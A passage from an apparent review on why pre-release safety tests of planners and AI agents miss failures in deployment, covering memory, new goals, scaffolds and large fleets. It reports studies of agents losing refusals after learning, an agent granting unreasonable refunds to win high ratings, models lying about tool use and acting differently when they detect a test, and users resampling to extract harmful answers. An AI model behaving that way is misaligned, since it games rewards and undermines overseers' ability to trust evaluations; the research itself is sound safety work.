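Besides learning from failed plans, the system tracks which actions it has rarely tried on each kind of object and tries them, even when no predicted reward depends on the result. Without this exploration, the score with Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 78.4% to 58.2%. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the version without exploration observed 449 distinct effects and the full version observed 920, though both correctly modelled nearly all the effects they saw. This exploration can find errors in the system's model that make a good plan look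 bad, which a search for rewards tends to miss.

Courtis and colleagues note that fitting the record does not guarantee accuracy on objects the system has never visited. The method also finds errors by acting on them. In a game, a failed plan wastes a few moves, but a robot that is wrong about a staircase may fall down it before correcting the error.

### When repair fails

Evidence of an error does not always lead to a better model. Aguilar Martín tried to repair the chess programs that lacked the tiebreak rule by showing the language model examples of the rule being applied. The table gives each program's accuracy on the check and its win rate against a planner with the correct rules, where 0.50 means they are evenly matched. Where two figures appear, they are for a smaller and a larger language model.

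| What the language model received | Accuracy | Learned the rule? | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete rules and random games | 100% | No | 0.28 |
| Also 3 to 11 examples from the program's own games, added over three rounds | 99.4% to 99.7%, and 0% in one round | No | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Also 54 examples from real games | 95.9% / 95.9% | No | 0.35 / 0.42 |
| Also 120 artificial positions | 91.6% / 0.4% | No | 0.35 / 0.05 |
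| Complete rules and 120 artificial positions | 100% | Yes | 0.53 |

With the added examples, accuracy fell below 100%, which exposed the fault, but no model learned the rule from them. The artificial positions could not arise in real play, and the larger model broke correct parts of the program while changing it to fit them. When the written rules included the tiebreak, the smaller model encoded it on its first attempt.

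Each repair row is based on one attempt per model or round and at most 40 games, so the differences in win rate are uncertain. The failure to learn the tiebreak rule is better established. Another 120 attempts started from incomplete rules and 40 to 200 games, with fresh games at each revision, and every resulting program lacked the tiebreak. With 200 starting games, the chance that none contained an example of the tiebreak was only 0.6%.

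*OPINE-World* shows that language models can infer rules from experience under other conditions. Its system used newer models, kept written notes of rival explanations, and could run its own experiments to decide between them. Aguilar Martín's result therefore describes one repair procedure with one family of models. Aguilar Martín also proves that, for any learner, data in which a rule never applied provide no grounds for preferring a model that has the rule over one that lacks it. For example, a robot that never returns to the ramp has no evidence from which to correct its predictions there.

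### Agents that accumulate experience

None of these experiments ran a self-test, let the system learn, and then repeated the test. Wang and colleagues, whose survey cites 163 works, note that few studies trace an error from a wrong prediction to its consequences. We therefore don't know how often a planner with an explicit world model passes a self-test and later fails it because of what it has learned. Most controlled evidence on safety after learning is about language-model agents instead.

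Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after several kinds of learning. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it used, while its weights stayed the same. It refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before this learning and 54.4% with the stored strategies. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

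An automatic procedure also revised another coding agent's steps to improve the agent's results on harmless programming problems. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The revised agent wrote three answers and chose among them, and this choice could favour a more detailed answer that was also more dangerous. This resembles best-of-N sampling with three candidates, so part of what the procedure learned was to search more widely.

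New tools brought risks that a test of the original agent could not have covered. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it on a similar one where security mattered. Averaged over eight language models, agents handled the later task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool had a flaw or because they left out a security check when using it.

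In the memory experiment, the stored strategies also made the agent's input longer, which might have weakened its refusals. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for input length. Its agents, again with fixed weights, gathered experience only from harmless tasks. The language model GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser tasks before gaining experience and 51% after. With extra instructions of the same length in place of the experience, it carried out 38%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. When the agents used a fixed memory built in advance, the rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, in some cases by less than two percentage points.

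Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to memories that describe how to complete tasks but seldom when to stop. Some of the rise came from greater ability. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent had previously been harmless in those cases because it could not complete the task. Adding memories of refused requests limited the rise, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

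A change in the agent's work can look like an effect of memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from Enron, an American energy company, sent before its collapse. Unsafe replies accumulated even when the assistant had no memory, because the messages became more numerous and more sensitive. To separate the two effects, they saved the assistant's memory at regular points and had the assistant answer the same 40 requests with each saved copy, without storing anything new. They counted a reply only if it was unsafe because of the memory and the assistant without memory had answered safely.

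In simulated medical and university offices, the rate of such replies rose to between 30% and 50% for several memory designs that searched widely through old records. It mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that kept only recent records. The requests were harmless, but they were chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates overstate what a typical user would see. The rate also rose with randomly chosen requests.

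Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that keep their notes in plain files on a user's computer. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine notes made the agents more likely to expose passwords and other credentials in all seven combinations of language model and software. The researchers suggest that the extra text diluted the safety instructions and made handling credentials seem normal. They had no control like Zhao and colleagues' extra instructions, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the notes' length from that of their content.

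*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that language-model agents also lose earlier abilities as they adapt, whether adapting changes their weights, memory, skills or workflow.

Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. When Shao and colleagues had language models train themselves on coding tasks the models had invented, safety fell little by little over 200 training steps. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent with a growing memory behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began offering refunds to earn high ratings. The experimenters tested it every ten rounds and had found no sign of the change at round 50.

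## What do new tasks and users change?

A planner that learns nothing after release can still search new plans if people give it new tasks. The goal determines which plans score well, and therefore which of the world model's predictions the planner relies on. A self-test checks the predictions that matter for the goals in the test, but other goals may depend on different predictions.

### How the goal directs the search

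Many planners score a plan by how close its predicted final state is to the goal. If the goal changes, the same candidate plans get different scores, and a different one can score best. With the cross-entropy method, a new goal also changes which plans the search considers. This can happen even when the planner, budget and world model stay the same.

Let P(g) be the share of test runs with goal g, and let p(R|g) be the probability that the planner enters a region R when it has that goal. Over the whole test, the probability of entering the region is

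p(R) = Σ P(g) · p(R|g).

If only the mix of goals changes after release, P(g) changes but p(R|g) does not. The probability of entering any region can then rise by at most the largest factor by which any goal's share grew, and this factor also limits the reach ratio. If one kind of delivery triples its share and no other grows by a larger factor, the limit is 3. If deployment includes a goal that the test left out, there is no limit.

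Suppose a robot works in a packing room and a cold store next to it. Its world model is accurate in the packing room but represents the cold store's icy floor as dry. On the ice, the robot brakes too late in one of every 20 deliveries. Every delivery in the self-test starts and ends in the packing room. The search may consider a detour through the cold store, but the robot never takes one because it scores worse than the direct route.

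| Test without a failure | Upper bound for packing-room deliveries | Upper bound for cold-store deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 packing-room runs | 0.3% | None |
| 1,000,000 packing-room runs | 0.0003% | None |

After release, half of the deliveries go to the cold store, so 2.5% of all deliveries fail. That is more than 8,000 times the bound from the million-run test. The extra runs made the developer more confident about the packing room but gave no information about the ice. A test of 150 runs in the cold store would have less than a 0.1% chance of missing the fault.

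Adding a few cold-store goals to the test would not help much. If one test delivery in 1,000 goes to the cold store, a test of 1,000 runs misses the fault about 95% of the time. A packing-room test could find an error about the cold store if the error made the cold store look like a shortcut, but this error does not.

### Experiments in which only the goal changed

In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained world models on recordings of four simulated tasks, then gave the planner new goals in the same surroundings. The planner used the cross-entropy method with the same settings throughout. Every position and action in the new tasks also occurred in the training recordings, but often in different combinations.

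Avoid-T is a new version of Push-T, one of the original tasks. The agent has to reach its goal without touching the T-shaped block. This needs only ordinary movement across a flat surface, yet a model trained on Push-T performed poorly. In the Push-T recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model can therefore predict those recordings well by predicting that a distant agent will move towards the block whatever action it takes, but this prediction will be wrong when a planner tries to move the agent away.

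Nam and colleagues looked for this shortcut by changing the action while keeping the state the same, then measuring how much the prediction changed. On all four original tasks, predictions changed less where the recorded behaviour was most uniform. This fits the failure on Avoid-T, although a prediction that changes little is not necessarily wrong.

They also trained models that received the true positions of objects instead of camera images. Planning with these models worked as well as before, or better, on the four new tasks that involved only free movement, including Avoid-T. It got worse on all four tasks that involved pushing or handling objects, and the prediction error often grew 10-fold to 1,000-fold. A new goal is therefore riskier when it requires new kinds of contact than when the agent only has to move somewhere else.

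Prediction accuracy on the new task can also mislead developers about how well a model will plan. In a two-room task with a new route, the image-based models predicted more accurately than on the original task, but planning with them got worse. Models given the true positions did not have this problem, so the likely cause is how the image-based models represent distances and the effects of actions.

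A single state missing from the training data can make planning fail. *Dueling World Models* (2026) describes a simulated building with four rooms in which each recorded run ended as soon as the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded steps started from the goal square. The model placed that square 10.5 squares away from its true position, although its average error elsewhere was about 0.005 squares. No plan could appear to end at the goal, and the planner never succeeded. When the researchers let the agent walk through the goal during data collection, the planner succeeded every time. The usual accuracy measures were perfect in both cases.

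New users may bring new surroundings as well as new goals. In tests on Push-T and similar tasks, *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that for most models, planning success fell sharply after even mild changes to features such as colour, shape or background.

### Preparing for every possible goal

In a small environment, a developer can prepare for goals that nobody has thought of yet. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into two phases. The system first explores without a goal. It then receives one and must plan for it using only the data it collected while exploring.

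During exploration, the method learns separate policies for reaching each state at each step of a run as often as possible. It then runs a random mixture of these policies, takes random actions after reaching the target state, and records the results. The world model is a table of how often each action in each state led to each next state.

Some states are so hard to reach that no policy gets there often enough to affect the result, and the method can ignore them. For the rest, Jin and colleagues prove that no policy takes a given action in a given state and step more than 2SAH times as often as the exploration does. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a run. This bound works like a reach ratio for single steps and holds for any later goal. With enough data, the model's predicted total reward is off by at most ε on average, for every policy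 and every goal at once. *World Action Planner* (2026) applies the result to planners with world models and points out that the guarantee does not weaken as the number of tasks grows.

The number of runs required grows roughly as

S²AH³ / ε².

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when the effects of actions may differ from step to step. For a single goal known in advance, the rate has S instead of S². The extra factor of S arises because each action can lead to up to S next states, and a later goal may depend on the probability of any of them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if exploration neglects a state, planning fails for a goal that puts all its reward there. Exploring once for all goals takes fewer samples than exploring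 separately for each when there are more goals than states.

One example is a floor of 25 squares with four possible moves, runs of ten steps and a reward of up to 1 per step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 2.5 million runs as the number needed to predict the total reward to within 1 point out of 10. With 250 squares, it gives 250 million. These are worst-case figures for an environment in which chance affects every move. If each move always had the same result, trying each of the 100 combinations of square and move once would be enough.

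If the number of exploration runs needed grows with the number of states, exploration is infeasible for a system that works from camera images. An image of just 64 black or white pixels has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible states. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, show that the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states if a known list of features determines the next state and the reward through linear formulas. But those features must contain information about how the environment works, which may be hard to provide. If only the value of the best policy is linear in the features, exploration can take exponentially many runs.

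A developer who knows roughly which goals to expect can use Ridel and Cohen's method to avoid the extra factor of S when the goals come from a fairly small set fixed in advance and the required accuracy is high.

### Replaying earlier users' requests

Earlier users' requests are one guide to what later users will ask for. OpenAI has tested this approach on language models, not on planners. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The model they planned to release then wrote the next reply.

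Another language model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or helping with violent crime. The share of replies showing each kind was used to forecast its rate after release. Once the new model was released, Williams and colleagues ran the same checks on real conversations and compared the results. In total, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models from August 2025 to March 2026.

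Across 60 combinations of model and behaviour, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the method can distinguish common from rare misbehaviour, but individual forecasts can still have large errors. With GPT-5.4, the actual rates ranged from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 replies, so a forecast could be wrong by a factor of three and still rank a behaviour roughly correctly.

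Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with an existing test of prompts that had caused trouble before. Where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing test in 7 of 13 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

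Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but some of its errors were large. The table gives four examples, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
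| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do this by a factor of 21, its largest error for that model. But replaying conversations with GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, would have revealed it before release.

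### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast could be wrong because users' conversations had changed since the earlier model, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment, with GPT-5.4 generating new replies. Any difference in the rate of misbehavior between these replies and the real ones came from the simulated environment, while any difference between replies to old and new conversations came from the change in conversations.

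The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test environment and real conditions. If the tests had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected.

This result is evidence that new users are not always the main reason a test fails to carry over. But it comes from one product over a few months, when most users probably kept asking for similar things. A larger change in users had a larger effect. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. They warn that their results do not show how well the method would work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

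A robot developer who replays earlier customers' deliveries in a simulator would face the same two sources of error. The environment is harder to reproduce when a system acts as well as talks, because the result of each action depends on the state of files, machines or other people. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate tool responses. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

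Even a perfect environment would miss some failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million misses it 90% of the time. The replay also stops after one reply, so it cannot show how a user would react to a bad answer or what the model would do next. In early trials, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned misbehaviour within a single reply.

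The method also cannot cover tasks that no earlier user tried. A new tool may lead users to make requests that appear nowhere in the old conversations, just as the packing-room deliveries contained no ice. The ChatGPT forecasts also left out some existing conversations, including those with attached files and those from business accounts or from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

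Some language models can also recognise a test and act differently in it. This is a gap in behaviour rather than reach, because the same request may get one response in a test and another in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias a result either way, since a model may behave well because of the test or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised simulated safety tests to make them more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged a test more realistic than a real conversation 26% of the time, up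 from 10%, and the revised tests drew out different misbehaviour, such as going along with harm hidden in routine work. However, recognising a test does not always change what a model does. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found little connection between recognising a test and acting differently across 37 open models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance of more than 1%.

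### The same model in different products

Users usually meet a model as part of a product. The software around the model, called a scaffold, includes its instructions, memory, tools and user interface. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is the scaffold and C is the context, including the users, their tasks and any human oversight.

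They give the example of two medical products built on the same model. One passes a patient's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about medical history, allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything. The products behave differently, but a test of the model alone gives the same result for both. That result shows how a product behaves only if the product's scaffold and context are the same as in the test or make no difference.

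To test whether scaffolds make a difference, Vishwarupe and colleagues collected 180 conversations from three models with four sets of instructions. Two raters, who did not know which instructions the model had received, scored from 0 to 2 how well each answer helped the user check it. One set of instructions asked the model to give this help. On questions with missing details, that set raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. Llama 4 Scout's average fell from 1.25 with no special instructions to 0.50 with that set. Each average covers only 12 conversations, and the scores measure how well answers help users check them, not harm. Even so, a scaffold's effect on one model poorly predicted its effect on another.

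The argument shows that testing the model alone can be insufficient, but not how much a scaffold usually changes the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured this in 60,112 evaluations of six models, with three scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points.

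The third scaffold split each question into parts for separate copies of the model to answer, and lowered the average score by 7.3 points. Splitting the questions often removed the multiple-choice options, so some of the drop may come from a change in the test rather than in the model's safety. The average also combines opposite effects on different models. On a benchmark that tests whether models flatter or agree with the user, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

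One objection to testing whole products is that there are too many of them, and that tests of the model alone are cheaper and easier to compare. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that comparison matters, and propose testing with a few standard scaffolds and stating which combinations of model, scaffold and context the evidence covers. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

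A planner's goals also depend on the software and people around it. One customer's ordering system may send the robot one delivery at a time, while another's sends ten with a shared deadline. The second customer's robot has to plan for goals that combine several deliveries, even if both warehouses have the same layout and both robots run the same planner and world model. A self-test with only single deliveries would not cover those plans.

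## What do many copies running at once change?

An operator can keep a planner's search budget, horizon, learned state and tasks the same as in the self-test and still deploy far more copies of it. The extra runs give a rare failure more chances to occur (repetition), but they don't change the risk of each run. That risk can rise if the operator compares the copies' plans and carries out only the one that looks best (selection), or lets the copies pass on what they find through a common memory or messages (sharing).

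### Repetition

Suppose that an error in a warehouse robot's world model leads each copy into an adversarial plan with probability one in a million per day. A self-test of 1,000 robot-days finds the error with probability

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%.

After release, 100,000 copies work for 30 days, which makes 3 million robot-days. The probability that at least one of them meets the error is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^3,000,000 ≈ 95%,

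and the expected number of failures is three.

The test result was correct. By the ln(1/δ)/N bound, 1,000 clean days put the daily failure rate below 0.3%, and the true rate is far lower. But for a fleet of 100,000, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300 failures a day, so the bound rules out few of the failure rates that matter to the manufacturer. A customer with one robot has a 0.003% chance of seeing this failure in a month, while the manufacturer has a 95% chance of hearing about at least one. Three failures in 3 million days of work would be an excellent record if they only dented boxes, but might lead to a recall if they injured people.

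The same arithmetic applies to language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query produces one a day on average if it receives a million queries a day. In the paper's tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always chose the most likely next token. When it was sampled 10,000 times on each question, 74% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

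Deployment can also keep growing after the test ends. Li of Epoch AI estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of AI chips had grown 2.6-fold. The two can differ because improvements in running AI models can be much larger than a chip's raw speed suggests, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*.

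If the robot fleet grew 4.6-fold a year, it would go from 100,000 copies to about 9.7 million in three years. The one-in-a-million failure would then occur about ten times a day instead of once every ten days. The test would have to grow from 1,000 robot-days to about 97,000 to stay in proportion to deployment. But Epoch AI's estimate covers all AI systems, so the number of copies of one product could grow faster or slower.

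Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use projected shipments of memory chips for 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many AI agents the resulting hardware could run. They count each continuously running session of a model as one agent, and calculate that the hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Delays in building data centres could postpone this capacity, and demand may not grow fast enough to use it all.

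### Selection

The reach ratio stays at 1 when copies work separately on the same mix of tasks. It can rise when someone chooses among their plans, because that choice is a search over the world model.

Suppose that 100 robots each plan the same delivery, and a dispatching program sends out the robot whose plan has the lowest predicted cost. Each planner on its own returns an adversarial plan once in 10,000 decisions, and adversarial plans always have lower predicted costs than working ones. The dispatcher then picks an adversarial plan with probability

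1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 ≈ 1%.

If the dispatcher picked one of the 100 plans at random, the probability of picking an adversarial plan would be 0.01%. If the robots instead made 100 separate deliveries, there would also be a 1% chance of at least one adversarial plan, but the other deliveries would still succeed. With the dispatcher, the fleet makes only one delivery, and an adversarial plan from any robot is enough to spoil it.

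A dispatcher that chooses among the finished plans of M copies is doing best-of-N sampling with one candidate from each copy, so it raises the risk at most M-fold. This limit holds even if each copy uses the cross-entropy method or tree search internally, as long as the copies search independently and the dispatcher compares only their final plans. The limit is weak, because the 0.3% bound from 1,000 clean test decisions by a single copy becomes 30% when the dispatcher chooses among 100 copies.

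Selection can also improve results, as a larger search budget can, because more copies are more likely to find a rare good plan.

People can do the selecting too. An operator might run a hundred robots on different settings for a month, then give the whole fleet the settings that earned the highest customer ratings. If some settings earn high ratings because they lead robots to hide damage, trying more settings makes the operator more likely to choose one of those. Similarly, a person who wants harmful instructions from a language model can send thousands of requests and keep the one that works.

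### Sharing

In the fleet of 100,000, some robot finds the one-in-a-million error after about ten days on average. Suppose its planner saves the plan and its low predicted cost in a shared memory, and from the next day every other robot has a use for the plan and adopts it. The expected number of failures in the 30 days then rises from three to about two million.

If the robot instead saves the outcome of carrying out the plan, and the others then avoid that plan, the expected number of failures falls to about one. Both cases are extremes, since few plans suit every robot and warnings rarely reach all of them at once. But the same memory can greatly increase the number of failures if it stores predictions, or greatly reduce it if it stores outcomes.

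A shared list of plans ranked by predicted cost favours adversarial plans. Recording outcomes corrects this only if the robot notices that the plan failed. Getting stuck against a wall is an obvious failure, but a robot that cracks the contents of a sealed box may record a success. Similarly, the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested took a high rating as evidence that an unreasonable refund had worked.

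*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) measured how strongly language-model agents respond to a shared record of earlier success. Nine agents each chose between option A, which had room for six jobs, and option B, which had room for two. Without the record, 19% of the agents chose A in one layout of the task and none did in another. With it, all nine chose A in all 24 runs. Sharing the record raised the number of completed jobs to six, from averages of 3.7 and 2.0 in the two layouts. But in each run A had no room for three of the agents, while both places at B stayed empty.

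In that experiment, the record pointed to an option that actually had more room. If a record pointed to an adversarial plan instead, the same uniform response could lead every copy to make the same error. A self-test of one copy with an empty memory would not measure this risk. The developer would have to test a group with its shared memory and count each run of the whole group as one trial.

### Copies that make the same choices

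Copies with the same weights and similar tasks tend to repeat each other's search. In the layout where no agent chose A without the record, nine agents in 12 runs made 108 identical choices. Adding more such copies would hardly have widened the search.

Suppose the fleet's 100,000 robots consist of 1,000 groups of 100. Within a group, every robot has the same map, tasks and random seed, so all 100 choose the same plan each day. The fleet then effectively runs 1,000 searches per day instead of 100,000.

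| Over 30 days | All robots search independently | 1,000 groups of 100 identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 3,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 95% | 3% |
| Robots that fail together | 1 | 100 |
| Expected number of robot failures | 3 | 3 |

Correlation makes the fleet less likely to find the error, but more robots fail when it does, so the expected number of failures stays the same. A manufacturer that could cope with three separate accidents might not be able to cope with 100 on one day, even though the grouped fleet would most likely have a month without accidents. Such a month is also weaker evidence of safety for this fleet, because it comes from 30,000 independent searches instead of 3 million. Similarly, a self-test on 100 identical robots contains only one independent run.

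Real copies fall somewhere between these cases. Their cameras see different scenes, and their planners draw different random samples. Even small differences in input may expose two copies that seem to have the same task to very different risks. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, and found that a rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

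The copies share the same world model even when their inputs differ. If that model wrongly represents a loading ramp as flat, the error is present in every copy, including those that have never considered the ramp. When one human driver misjudges the ramp, other drivers may still judge it correctly, but every copy of the robot's planner will misjudge it once it has a reason to plan a route that way or receives such a route from another copy. Similarly, someone who finds a request that draws a harmful answer from one copy of a language model can try it on all the others.

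### Agents that work as a group

Testing one copy also doesn't show how copies behave when they divide up work or compete for resources. Two 2026 studies comparing groups of language-model agents with a single agent show that a result for one agent may not carry over to several copies of it. The studies measured group behaviour, not errors in a world model, so they are not evidence that groups exploit more of those errors.

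In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program could not both catch nearly every case and keep costs down, so the agents had to weigh one goal against the other. Programs built by a team of one manager and eight programmers caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6, but only about one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task in the study, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

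Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked the finished system less often and were more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it.

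In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user but shared a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four simulated settings, one agent acting for everyone did better than a team with one agent per user. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could send messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, and the single agent achieved 64%. Larger teams were often less active. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, although the scenarios also differed between the two team sizes.

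Groups did not always act on the information they received. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams sometimes missed an urgent patient's deadline when the facts about that patient arrived in several calls. In 80% of those cases, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Clearer booking instructions raised the teams' overall success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Agents in the shared-record experiment followed what they received far more consistently, so how fast an error would spread through a group depends on the task and the instructions as well as on how the copies are connected.

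### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

A test with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but it does not show how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure that closeness and use it to predict what will happen with many more queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. For example, a query that the model refuses once might get a harmful answer once in 5,000 tries.

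Suppose that n queries in deployment have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n. If the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

Repetition makes a rare behavior more likely to occur at least once. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63%, even though no single query is dangerous on its own. Jones and colleagues also forecast the highest single probability among the n queries, which they call the worst-query risk. This risk matters for selection because a person who finds that query can keep using it.

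A test of 1,000 queries will probably not contain the worst query out of 100,000, so they estimate it from the upper tail of the test results. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with scores above ψ. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, predicts one of three shapes for the far end of such a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the shape for which

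ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

with a negative slope a. This is a straight line, and they fit it to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, which gives

ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting ψ_n back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. On a straight line through these points, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent by 1.5, so 6 and 4 are followed by about 2.7 and 1.8. One query in 10,000 should then have a probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a probability above 1.7%. The worst query in the test would produce a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries, while the worst in a deployment of 100,000 queries would do so about once in 60.

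Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each, using some to represent the test and others to represent deployment. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute from the model's token probabilities without sampling. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training.

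When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were that close. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, where 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

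| Forecast | Straight line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line forecast of the worst-query risk was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A forecast that is too low is a safety problem because it could lead a developer to release a system that needs more work. But an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. With only ten points to fit, the line can also change noticeably from one test set to another.

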